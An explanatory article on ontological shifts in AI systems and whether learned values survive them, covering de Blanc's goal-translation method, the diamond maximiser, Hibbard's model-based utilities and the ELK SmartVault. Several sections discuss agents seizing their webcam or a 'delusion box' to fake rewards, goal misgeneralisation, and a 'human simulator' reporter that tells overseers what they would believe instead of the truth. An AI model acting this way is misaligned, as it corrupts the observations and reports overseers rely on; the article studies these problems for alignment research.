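# Ontological shifts in AI systems and the stability of learned values

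## What is an ontology in an AI system, and when does it shift?

An AI system's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to predict events or choose actions. Programmers write the concepts into some systems, such as the pieces and squares of a chess program, but most current systems learn theirs from data during training. If a system has goals, they apply to the world through the same concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, points out that a machine that maximises the number of paperclips needs something in its model of the world that stands for paperclips. An ontological shift is a change in a system's concepts. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, study these shifts because a goal that fitted the old concepts may fit the new ones differently, or not at all. There is plenty of evidence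 on whether systems' concepts change, but little evidence that their values change as a result.

### The basic terms

When someone reads 21 degrees off a household thermometer, the reading is an observation. The temperature of the room is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and a model infers from observations. People successfully used temperature to predict when ice would melt or milk would spoil for a long time before physicists explained it as the motion of molecules. The new explanation changed the account of what caused the readings without changing the readings themselves.

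An ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations a system uses to model the world. Before the molecular theory, the ontology used to explain a thermometer contained bodies and their temperatures. The theory added molecules with masses and speeds, from which a physicist could calculate temperature. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* describes a good ontology as compact, fairly accurate and valid for nearly everything in its domain; chemistry has atoms, molecules and reactions, and economics has agents, resources and trades. One system can hold several ontologies at once, just as a physicist who cooks has one for physics and another for cooking.

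A world model is whatever inside a system lets it predict what will happen, including what would follow from its own actions. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) splits it into an account of which states of the world produce which observations (a room at 21 degrees moves the needle to 21) and an account of how actions change the state (lighting the stove warms the room). A world model can be wrong, as when a delivery drone's map marks a motorway as the customer's address. Usage varies, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and robot controllers. The model may be an explicit component that engineers built to predict, or it may be implicit, a by-product of training for something else. Zhu counts large language models as having implicit models, because the text they learn to continue is full of actions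 and their consequences.

Nobody labels the concepts inside a neural network. When the network processes an input, the pattern of activity across its units is its representation of that input. A feature is a direction or component of the representation that responds to one identifiable property, such as heat. Features are the main evidence about a network's ontology, but a feature that responds to heat may play no part in what the network predicts or does. To test whether it does, researchers alter the feature and check whether the network's behaviour changes as if the object had become hotter or colder.

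### How concepts change, and on what occasions

In a refinement, one concept splits into several. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and has always treated the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same thing. The species then learns from physics that the two are warm in different ways. LessWrong's *ontology identification*, an article on a discussion site about reasoning and AI, uses a real example from chemistry, the discovery that carbon includes carbon-12 and carbon-14, which form the same bonds and differ by two neutrons. Everything that the old concept covered still exists after a refinement, but it is now unsettled whether a goal that mentioned the old concept applies to each of the new concepts.

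Replacement is more drastic, since the old concept has no successor. Eighteenth-century chemists explained heat as caloric, a weightless fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Nothing in the molecular theory of heat corresponds to caloric, so a goal of collecting it would no longer refer to anything. A shift that leaves a goal without a clear meaning is usually called an ontological crisis, which LessWrong illustrates with a believer's loss of faith.

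Growth adds a concept and leaves the others in place, as when someone who knew only bodies and temperatures learns about molecules. This can still cause problems, because a new concept can open up options that the goal doesn't rank. Real episodes mix these patterns. The molecular theory of heat added molecules, dropped caloric and tied temperature to motion, all within a few decades. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) uses the philosophy of science to examine the same range of cases, from simple reduction of one theory to another to incommensurability, where two theories lack common terms.

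Learning ordinary facts does not count as an ontological shift. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses "ontic shift" only for coming to believe that some particular thing exists, such as a dog called Fido. In its usage, an ontological shift would be to conclude that there are no such things as dogs, or to completely revise what a dog is.

A system's concepts can change during training, as features form, split and disappear. They can also differ between a model and its larger successor. Neither model changes in that case, but the shift affects whatever the developer carries over from one to the other, such as a written goal, a scoring rule or a monitoring tool. Concepts can change during use as well. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent uses one world model written in plain language and another written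 in code. When a reward arrives, or when the agent revises its description of the goal, a component converts that description into yes-or-no conditions on the objects in the current level. This is a small instance of rebinding, which means redefining a goal's terms so that they apply within a new ontology.

An agent's ontology can therefore shift without a revolution in physics. LessWrong's article on ontology identification predicts that an agent will find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before it discovers anything new about what they are made of.

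### Shift within a system and mismatch between parties

A concept mismatch exists when two parties, such as a person and an AI system, have different ontologies at the same time. It can exist without any shift. For example, a network may always sort photographs of dogs by fur texture, while its users sort them by shape. A shift can also reduce a mismatch, if further training brings the network's categories closer to those of its users.

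Both situations nevertheless lead to the same mathematical problem, which is to take a term defined over one set of latent variables and find its counterpart in another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain those observations by different latent variables, and ask when one agent's variables must be functions of the other's. They ask the same question about scientific concepts and the theories that succeed them. The mathematics is the same whether the two models belong to different parties or to one party at different times. The situations differ in practice because a developer can store a copy of a network from before a shift and examine it beside the later one, but nobody can examine a user's concepts that way.

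### Why a capable agent can be expected to have a world model

All this would matter less if a system could be highly capable without modelling the world. A thermostat does its job with no model, but Levine points out that if someone wires its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool the room harder as the room gets colder. A device that kept succeeding after such rewirings would have to keep track of what its output does. Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt that formalizes this intuition for agents that stay near-optimal across a wide range of changes to their surroundings.

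Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a companion result about agents that can achieve many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, each of them reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the complete state, has at least two actions and does not choose at random. Its goals consist of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Under these assumptions the agent's choices are enough to estimate *P*, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another given state, and the estimate P̂ satisfies

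$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch what it does can reconstruct how its environment works. For an outcome with an even chance (*P* = 0.5), watching an agent that reaches 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101 gives the probability to within about 0.075. Making the estimate ten times more precise requires goals roughly a hundred times deeper. The bound also covers agents that usually fail, provided they still sometimes succeed on long enough goals.

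*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes an extraction method that resembles a series of bets. The agent has to perform an action in a certain state, say, 100 times. Its first move commits it to aiming for either at most *k* arrivals at the target state or more than *k*. If the true probability of arrival is 0.3, a competent agent bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switches near *k* = 30, so the switching point indicates the probability.

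Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues showed that even a perfect agent of this sort reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. They also tried the extraction on agents trained in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, yet the average error still fell with depth at about the predicted rate. Cifuentes has since extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments the agent sees only in part, and shown that a less general agent suffices.

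The theorem gives good reason to expect a capable agent to have a world model, but it doesn't show which concepts the agent uses in that model. The mathematician chooses the list of states beforehand, and the recovered probabilities are expressed in terms of those states. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they recover the true dynamics rather than the agent's own subjective model, and that their proof leaves open whether the agent uses the model to plan.

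*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines the value function of an agent trained by reward alone in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. A value function is the part of the network that forecasts future reward, and is distinct from the agent's values. The researchers changed one element of a game state at a time and recorded the forecast. A player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, so a forecast that reflects this rule should be highest when both are present. This was true in 95.6% of 3,483 states. The forecast followed the equivalent rule for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, in 87.7% of states tested, and it was higher for a ripe plant than an unripe one in 99.3%. In copies of the network saved at different stages of training, these orderings became more reliable as the agent began to succeed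 at the relevant task, which roughly indicates when each concept formed.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. Naderi and colleagues trained the main agent from a single random seed, chose the expected orderings themselves and drew these test states from moments just before a success. The test also failed for stone, which is so common that having the right tool usually lowered the forecast. Because diamonds and pickaxes were already separate symbols in the network's input, the experiment could show that the network had learned rules about them, but could hardly show that it had discovered these concepts itself.

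### What people mean by an AI system's values

In discussions of AI, "values" can mean at least three different things. The oldest is a utility function that a designer writes, which gives every outcome a number for the agent to maximise. LessWrong's article gives the example of measuring diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Because such a function is written out explicitly, argument and proof are the right tools for working out how a new ontology would affect it. Experiments on trained networks have little bearing on this question, and the proofs do not automatically apply to large language models, which contain no such function.

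A trained system has a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed, and people speak of the goal implicit in that policy. Developers know the reward they used in training, but Levine warns that the agent often does not adopt this reward as its goal, especially in conditions unlike those of training. Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only on the training data. Evidence of the agent's actual goal comes from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations and from interventions on the network's features.

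Behaviour alone cannot show which goal and world model a system has, because many combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. A robot that turns away from a warm room may have the goal of staying cool, or it may have a map on which the door is locked. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by assuming that the goal is known. That assumption is unsafe after an ontological shift, when the world model has by definition changed, and a change in behaviour does not by itself show that the system's values have changed.

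Researchers often measure a language model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes many times and fitting a utility function to its answers. The method relies on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If preferences among gambles are complete, free of cycles, continuous and unaffected by mixing in a common third option, some utility function reproduces them, and it is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Richens and colleagues note that current agents do not satisfy rationality axioms of this sort, so a fitted function is at best an approximate summary. It is direct evidence of how the model answers, but researchers need a separate test to find out whether the model acts accordingly when it has tools and a task.

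A learned value is a stable tendency, produced by training, to favour some outcomes or actions over others. It can appear in a system's policy or in its answers. Most of the theory concerns a utility function that is specified by a designer rather than learned.

### What it would mean for a value to be stable

The simplest standard is that the words stay the same. For example, the written goal still contains "warmth", or the language model still generates statements that it values honesty. A stricter standard is that the system makes the same choices in familiar situations. The strictest is that it also makes the choices the original value would have called for in new situations.

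A change can easily meet one of these standards without meeting another. Arbital's warmth-loving species may start saying "disordered molecular motion" instead of "warmth" but make the same choices as before, still preferring a warm summer to a cold winter. It could also keep the word "warmth" but choose differently, if it learned about molecules and decided that only a heat not made of parts was ever worth having.

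An agent's choices in familiar situations are easy to test, but they can be misleading evidence of whether its values have changed. Suppose an agent has made diamonds only from carbon-12. After learning nuclear physics, it might redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons, or as a nucleus with six protons and six neutrons. Both definitions fit every diamond it has made so far, but only the first includes carbon-14. Familiar choices can also change when the agent's values haven't. If an agent chooses a glowing lamp for warmth and then learns that the lamp gives off no heat, it will stop choosing the lamp, though it values warmth as much as before.

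It is also hard to say what "the same" choice would be in a new situation. Arbital proposes that, by default, whatever a valued thing turns out to consist of should inherit its value. This is a norm, not a prediction of what agents will do. The default gives no clear answer when the parts differ, as with the chilli and the fireplace. LessWrong's article concludes that rebinding a goal's terms in such cases is itself a decision about values. An experimenter testing stability in new situations must therefore state beforehand whether carbon-14 counts.

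## Why can a better world model leave a goal undefined?

If an agent replaces its world model with one that has different states, a utility function written for the old states assigns no value to the new ones, even if the new model predicts better. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers defined that goal in terms of moving atoms. After the agent switches to quantum physics, its model may contain no atoms, in which case it can no longer work out which outcomes are better. Pärnpuu credits de Blanc with first defining this problem.

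### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's argument needs only a few symbols. Call the old ontology *O*₀ and the new one *O*₁. The goal is a function *U* on the states of *O*₀. To apply it to the states of *O*₁, the agent needs a map φ that takes each new state to the old state it corresponds to:

$$U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad \varphi: O_1 \to O_0, \qquad U \circ \varphi: O_1 \to \mathbb{R}$$

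The agent evaluates a state in its new model by using a map φ to find the corresponding state in its old model, then looking up that old state's utility. The map runs from new to old because only the old states have utilities. The utility function *U* does not determine φ, so two agents with the same goal and the same new model could choose differently if they used different maps.

De Blanc lets φ assign each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The new state's utility is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. With *n*₀ old states and *n*₁ new ones, φ is a table with *n*₀ rows and *n*₁ columns, and each column sums to 1.

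His method for choosing φ covers finite state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the new state produces a sensor reading. A transition matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of each next state given the previous state and action *x*, and an output matrix *A* gives the probability of each reading given the new state. The possible actions and readings stay the same when the model changes, so the translation can be based on them.

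Since both models describe the same reality, de Blanc expects them to have a similar structure. If they differ only in how someone labelled the states, φ should pair the states off exactly, and if they differ slightly, φ should come close to doing so. To measure closeness he adds a second map, from old to new, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. He then looks for the pair of maps that best allows each model to simulate the other, a relation that computer scientists call bisimulation. It involves four comparisons:

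1. Translate a new state into the old model with φ, apply an action there and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to the new model's own prediction, so φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ.
2. Simulate the old model with the new one in the same way, so that φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹ is close to *T*₀ˣ.
3. Translate a new state into the old model and take the old model's prediction of the sensor reading. *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁.
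4. Translate an old state into the new model and predict the reading there. *A*₁φ⁻¹ should be close to *A*₀.

De Blanc measures each error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution *q* approximates another, *p*:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. It grows as *q* gives less probability to outcomes that *p* makes likely, and it is infinite if *q* rules out something that *p* allows. De Blanc treats each model's own matrix as *p* and the translated version as *q*, adds up the divergences of the columns, and chooses the maps that minimise the total:

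$$\sum_{x} D_{KL}(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi) + D_{KL}(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \varphi) + \sum_{x} D_{KL}(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \varphi^{-1}) + D_{KL}(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \varphi^{-1})$$

The formula printed in his paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which gives the matrices incompatible sizes, so the terms above follow his explanation in the text instead.

### Four squares that turn out to be five

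De Blanc tested the criterion on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps any small change that reduces the error. The search found several local solutions. The table gives the best result of ten runs. Each row corresponds to a column of φ and shows how φ spreads one new square over the four old ones.

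| New square | Old first | Old second | Old third | Old fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The end squares in the new model correspond to the end squares in the old one, the new second square corresponds to the old second, and the new fourth corresponds to the old third. The new middle square has no counterpart, and the map splits it almost evenly between the old second and third squares.

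One step through the corridor shows where the remaining error comes from. In the new model, a step left from the right end always leads to the fourth square. The translated version starts at the old right end and moves to the old third square, which φ⁻¹ then maps to the new fourth square with probability 0.715 and to the middle square with probability 0.283. The divergence for this step is log(1/0.715), or about 0.34 with natural logarithms. The search could not remove the error by always mapping the old third square to the new fourth, because the translated step right from the new second square could then never reach the middle square, and the divergence there would be infinite.

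The goal "right end" gives the old squares the utilities (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying these by φ gives the new squares the utilities (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the goal carries over exactly, as de Blanc intended.

De Blanc's paper does not apply his matrix to any other goal, but suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square. Its old utilities would be (0, 1, 0, 0), and the same multiplication gives (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The new second square keeps its full value, but the middle square is now worth about half that. This agent would rather stand on the middle square for certain than take a 40% chance of reaching the second square and a 60% chance of ending up at a wall.

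Nothing in the original goal called for that preference. An agent that wanted to be one step from the left wall would have no reason to value the middle square. If it had wanted to be a third of the way along, its target would now lie between the second and third squares. The old utilities fit both descriptions, and the map sets the new ones by how well the squares predict one another. The published example avoids this problem because its goal concerns one of the two places that the sensor can identify by itself.

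De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. In his matrices, the end squares always come back as themselves, but the middle square does so with a probability of only 0.276 and more often comes back as one of its neighbours.

Readers questioned de Blanc's method soon after it appeared. In a LessWrong discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* (jimrandomh, 2011), one commenter asked why he had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution is treated as the true one. Another thought specific algorithms were "highly premature" while so many philosophical questions about ontologies remained open. Colthurst (2013) objected that *U*(φ(*x*)) becomes a staircase when the new model is much finer than the old. If ten new positions correspond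 to each old one, the utility stays flat for ten positions and then jumps. A reader replied that φ is probabilistic, so the new utility has to be an average. Averaging can smooth the steps, as it does for the middle square, but the smoothed values then depend on the error measure.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it was computationally intractable for large ontologies. In practice, he expected programmers to define a utility function on one ontology they understood and have it translated automatically into a family of others before they switched the agent on. The utility function would then always be defined, provided the programmers had foreseen every kind of model the agent might use.

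### The diamond maximiser

A corridor has so few states that a programmer can list them all. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, which Pärnpuu attributes to the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers an agent that has unlimited computing power and the whole physical universe to model. The task is to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Yudkowsky chose diamond because a count of suitably bonded carbon atoms seems to define it exactly, so any remaining difficulty is unlikely to come from a vague goal.

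AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as a repeated exchange in which the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. It gives a program of length *l* bits a prior weight of 2⁻ˡ, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward according to the rest. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what would be difficult even with unlimited computation.

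AIXI has no predefined part that represents diamonds, because only the inputs and outputs of its programs have a known meaning. The inputs are the agent's actions, and the outputs are predicted observations and rewards. If the agent has a webcam, a programmer knows which output bits stand for the webcam's picture, but the steps in between can take any form. One program might model every atom in the room in an unknown format. In another of Arbital's examples, the program simulates a universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves and then works out what the webcam will record next. A function that counts diamonds would have to find them inside either program, and no general rule exists for doing so.

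The next attempt, which Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, fixes the format in advance by considering only universes made of classical atoms that follow the physics of about 1900. Every atom in its model has a type, with carbon as type 6, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmer can then write a utility function that counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four others of type 6. To remove two further obstacles, Arbital assumes that the classical laws have been adjusted to fit everything the programmers have observed so far, and that the agent knows how to compute its own webcam picture from any simulated universe.

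Then the agent observes a quantum experiment. It cannot conclude that the world is quantum-mechanical, because none of its hypotheses describes such a world. The simplest hypothesis that fits the result is that a universe of classical atoms contains an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. According to Arbital, it is not obvious what the agent would do. There is no reason to expect it to make diamonds as its programmers understood them.

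Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about diamonds made from fundamental carbon, and argues that the description is exact. Imagine a second agent that does believe in quarks, but gives the same utility *c* to every universe that contains them. Let *D* be the amount of diamond in a universe of fundamental atoms. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

$$E[U \mid a] = P(\text{quarks}) \cdot c + P(\text{atoms}) \cdot E[D \mid a, \text{atoms}]$$

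The first term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action ranks highest. Even if the agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives among quarks, its choices depend only on the remaining one-in-a-million chance that it doesn't. It therefore acts as it would if it considered quarks impossible.

Most people would expect a sensible agent to conclude that carbon had always been nuclei with six protons and to count those instead. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's φ doesn't qualify because it applies only to finite models and takes too much computation for large ones.

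A formula would still have to specify whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and an agent can know all the relevant chemistry and nuclear physics without knowing the answer. Arbital compares the case to the moral status of chimpanzees. People formed the category "person" from whole human minds and later learned that minds have parts. Chimpanzees have some of those parts, including many of the same brain regions, but they have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions would settle whether chimpanzees count, although it might look like a technical change. A rule such as de Blanc's would probably count carbon-14 as carbon because carbon-14 forms the same bonds as carbon-12, but that would make predictive similarity the test of value. Arbital suggests treating the formal part separately, by asking how an agent could rebind "carbon" if carbon-12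 were the only isotope, and how it could recognise doubtful cases and refer them to someone.

Even if it never discovered new physics, a practical agent would have to apply its goal at several levels of detail, modeling wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, there was no known formal theory of how to assign probabilities in a model with such levels.

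### Can a different kind of goal avoid the problem?

One way to avoid translation is to define the goal over something that never changes. De Blanc points out that an agent's possible sensory inputs stay the same through every change of model. AIXI's goal, the total of its reward signal, is defined over these inputs, so it cannot become undefined. De Blanc rejects the approach because programmers care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may be able to manipulate it. According to Arbital, if AIXI's goal were to see pictures of diamonds, we should expect it to build something to take control of the webcam and show it pictures.

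Ring and Orseau formalized this worry, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) sets out their argument. They added a "delusion box" to the environment, which lets the agent replace its observations with any it likes. Let *P* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward, out of a maximum of 1, that it can earn without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and declining it is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*), so using it is certain to be better once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). For an agent that can earn 0.9 without the box, the threshold is about 0.91, and the agent can pass it by exploring until it is nearly sure that the box exists. Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. The arguments also do not apply to agents that seek only knowledge, which Ring and Orseau did not expect to use the box consistently.

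Hibbard's alternative is to define the goal over the agent's learned model of the environment. The agent first infers the most probable model *q* from its history *h* of actions and observations. It then averages the utility over the sequences *z* of hidden states that the model could have gone through:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point whenever its previous action matches the bit. It can observe the bit through a sensor, which it can also overwrite. If it leaves the sensor alone, it can predict the bit on three steps out of four and must guess on the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the sensor, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5. Since the utility function refers to the bit in the model and not to the sensor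 reading, the agent has no reason to deceive itself. Hibbard adds that the incentive to leave the sensor alone disappears in a fully predictable environment, where an agent that has learned the rules no longer needs to observe the bit.

Model-based utility functions deal with self-deception, but someone must still specify which part of the model the goal refers to. The agent has not yet learned its model when the programmers write the goal, so they have to describe what they mean and rely on the agent to find it. In Hibbard's other example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed" by either of two sensors. This works because the learned model has exactly one such variable. Hibbard acknowledges that there might be none, or several, and that what a description matches may change as the agent keeps learning. He assumes that a matching algorithm exists and does not discuss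 how it would work.

He also proved, under certain assumptions, that an agent would never choose to rewrite its own utility function. But even an unchanged utility function may no longer refer to the same thing when the agent's world model changes.

Arbital describes two ways programmers could specify diamond. They could restrict the agent to models written in a language of objects and causes, then search every model it adopts for a category whose members have the structure of carbon: six small particles of one kind, six of another and six of a third, with bonds to four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. This requires a good guess about how future models will represent carbon. They could also define diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Both methods could fail if the best explanation the agent can find in the permitted language is a simulation of some other program, as happened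 with AIXI-atomic.

The agent could also ask its programmers whenever it is unsure. Arbital argues that the agent would then need a definition of "programmer", which can fail in the same way. An agent that looks for programmers made of carbon atoms will not find any in a universe of quantum fields.

A commenter on the Arbital page found this unconvincing, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have had the same response independently. The commenter argued that an agent that learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same mechanism to work it out again under a new physics. More likely, its beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its other beliefs. The regress arises only if someone hard-codes the definition in terms of one ontology. The commenter thought everyone already regarded such hard-coding as a dead end for real systems, and considered it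 almost as obvious a dead end for diamonds.

This is a good answer to the regress, and it suggests that for a system that learns its concepts, the problem is less about definition than the diamond example implies. It leaves open whether a learned concept would keep referring to the right thing, which has led researchers to consider training a system to translate its concepts into human ones. Asking the programmers may also work well in practice if they can read each change to the agent's model as it happens, or if most changes leave the important levels alone. Pärnpuu observed in 2016 that programmers had so far avoided the problem by keeping control of the representations. For a neural network that learns its own features, programmers would first have to find out what the features stand for.

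### Does an agent ever abandon its ontology?

In an informal typology of these crises, which LessWrong's guide *Ontological Crisis* dates to October 2011, Stuart Armstrong asked what would happen if methods like de Blanc's failed. He imagined an agent that maximises pleasure over time, and then learns from relativity that time passes at different rates for people who move at different speeds. The agent might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move.

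He gave the highest danger rating to a goal that resembled the original with a lot of noise added, because the change would be harder to detect than a scrambled goal. With only a little noise, some of the original safety precautions might still work. He also considered a scrambled goal very dangerous if the agent could still pursue it, though people might notice how strange it was. He saw little danger in an agent whose goal had become something it could not influence, because it would probably do nothing. An agent that could no longer make sense of the world would be harmless, but he thought this very unlikely, since the agent's own reasoning had led it to the new model.

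One commenter doubted that an agent would do nothing if it could hardly influence its goal. It might gather resources to find out whether it had any influence, or choose actions for their effects in unlikely worlds where it did. AIXI-atomic does the latter.

The same commenter raised a more basic objection. Suppose designers write an agent's prior (the hypotheses it can consider and their initial weights) and its utility function in the same terms. The agent can then never abandon its ontology. It will either become more and more confused or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, model its new observations using the old concepts. The utility function still applies, although it may no longer correspond to reality as the designers intended. De Blanc instead assumes that his agent switches from one ontology to another.

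AIXI-atomic is an example of the richer kind of agent, and it supports the objection on a narrow point. Because its prior is fixed, the amount of fundamental diamond stays well defined throughout, so the agent has no ontological crisis in the strict sense of a goal that has lost its definition. But the agent now acts for the sake of a universe that does not exist, so it still fails to pursue what its programmers intended.

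The corridor shows how close the two situations can be, although neither de Blanc nor the commenter worked out this case. Here the confused agent can only believe that the corridor has four squares, and it explains surprises by supposing that some of its steps fail. The corridor really has five squares, so the agent will conclude that about a quarter of its steps fail on each crossing, but it will have no explanation for why exactly one fails every time.

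A richer set of hypotheses might allow for squares that take two steps to cross. The agent can then explain everything it sees by supposing that either the second or the third square is a double one. The real middle square has the full value of "second square" if it is part of a double second square, and no value if the third square is the double one. The observations fit both possibilities, so an agent that keeps its old ontology and considers them equally likely will value the middle square at one half. De Blanc's map, which translates the goal into a new ontology, gave nearly the same value, 0.503. Nobody decided in either case that the middle square should be worth that much.

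The commenter also doubted that anyone would build a capable system by writing its prior and utility function in the same terms. For more realistic systems, the commenter expected the important question to be how values generalise to new situations of every kind. The commenter thought that values that generalised well before an ontological crisis would very probably still do so during one. Examples with hand-written goals cannot test that prediction, because it is about systems that learn their values along with their concepts.

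## Can an AI be trained to translate its concepts into ours?

Programmers wrote the goals in the corridor and diamond examples, but values that nobody has written down raise the same difficulty. In his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that what people value depends on latent variables in their models of the world. Someone who wants strangers to be happy cares about their happiness, which nobody can observe directly, rather than the smiles that suggest it. People can even care about things they will never find out, such as whether someone who went missing ten years ago is living a good life.

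Wentworth's most awkward example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing they are. An AI with an accurate model of the world has no variable for ghosts, so it cannot evaluate the goal. It could adopt the person's model, in which the goal makes sense, but then its predictions would get worse. Trees are an easier case, because even an alien with a very different model could notice that studying one tree gives it information about others. That pattern exists whether or not anyone has a word for it. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in one model, if any, correspond to a given latent variable in another, and what "correspond" means.

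Asking people for their judgements does not get around this. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which are better. The person marks down worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the AI learns to prefer worlds where mass killings go unreported. The AI's model may well contain the killings, but nobody thought to ask about them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to train an AI to report such facts itself.

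### The SmartVault and its two reporters

The report's main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI uses a predictor, which takes the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera will record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video this model rates highest.

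Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But the predictor probably couldn't get that video right unless its calculations took the screen into account. The developers therefore add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in the complicated ones.

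To work out what this training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The human network might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's network might have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Two quite different reporters would then do equally well in training:

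- The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the human variable to match.
- The human simulator ignores the points. It takes only the actions and the predicted video, and calculates what a person who saw them would conclude.

When a fake sits on the pedestal, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. On the training cases, where people can tell what happened, both give the same answers and get the same scores. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

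Better training data would help up to a point. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the answers, knowing what really happened. A reporter that imitates the onlookers would fail on those cases, but one that draws the best possible conclusions using human concepts would pass, because it would spot any trick a human operator could think of. It would still miss an attack that relied on a property of transistors unknown to people. The developers could also try to find the network that predicts best and have people adopt it as their own. In the worst case, that network has no variable for diamonds or robbers, and people who adopted it could no longer label anything except the video itself.

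### Why a wider gap favours the wrong reporter

Since the training answers cannot distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues considered penalties based on how a reporter works. They rejected a penalty as soon as they found one possible case, however unlikely, in which it would fail, because they wanted a method that would work no matter what a future system learned.

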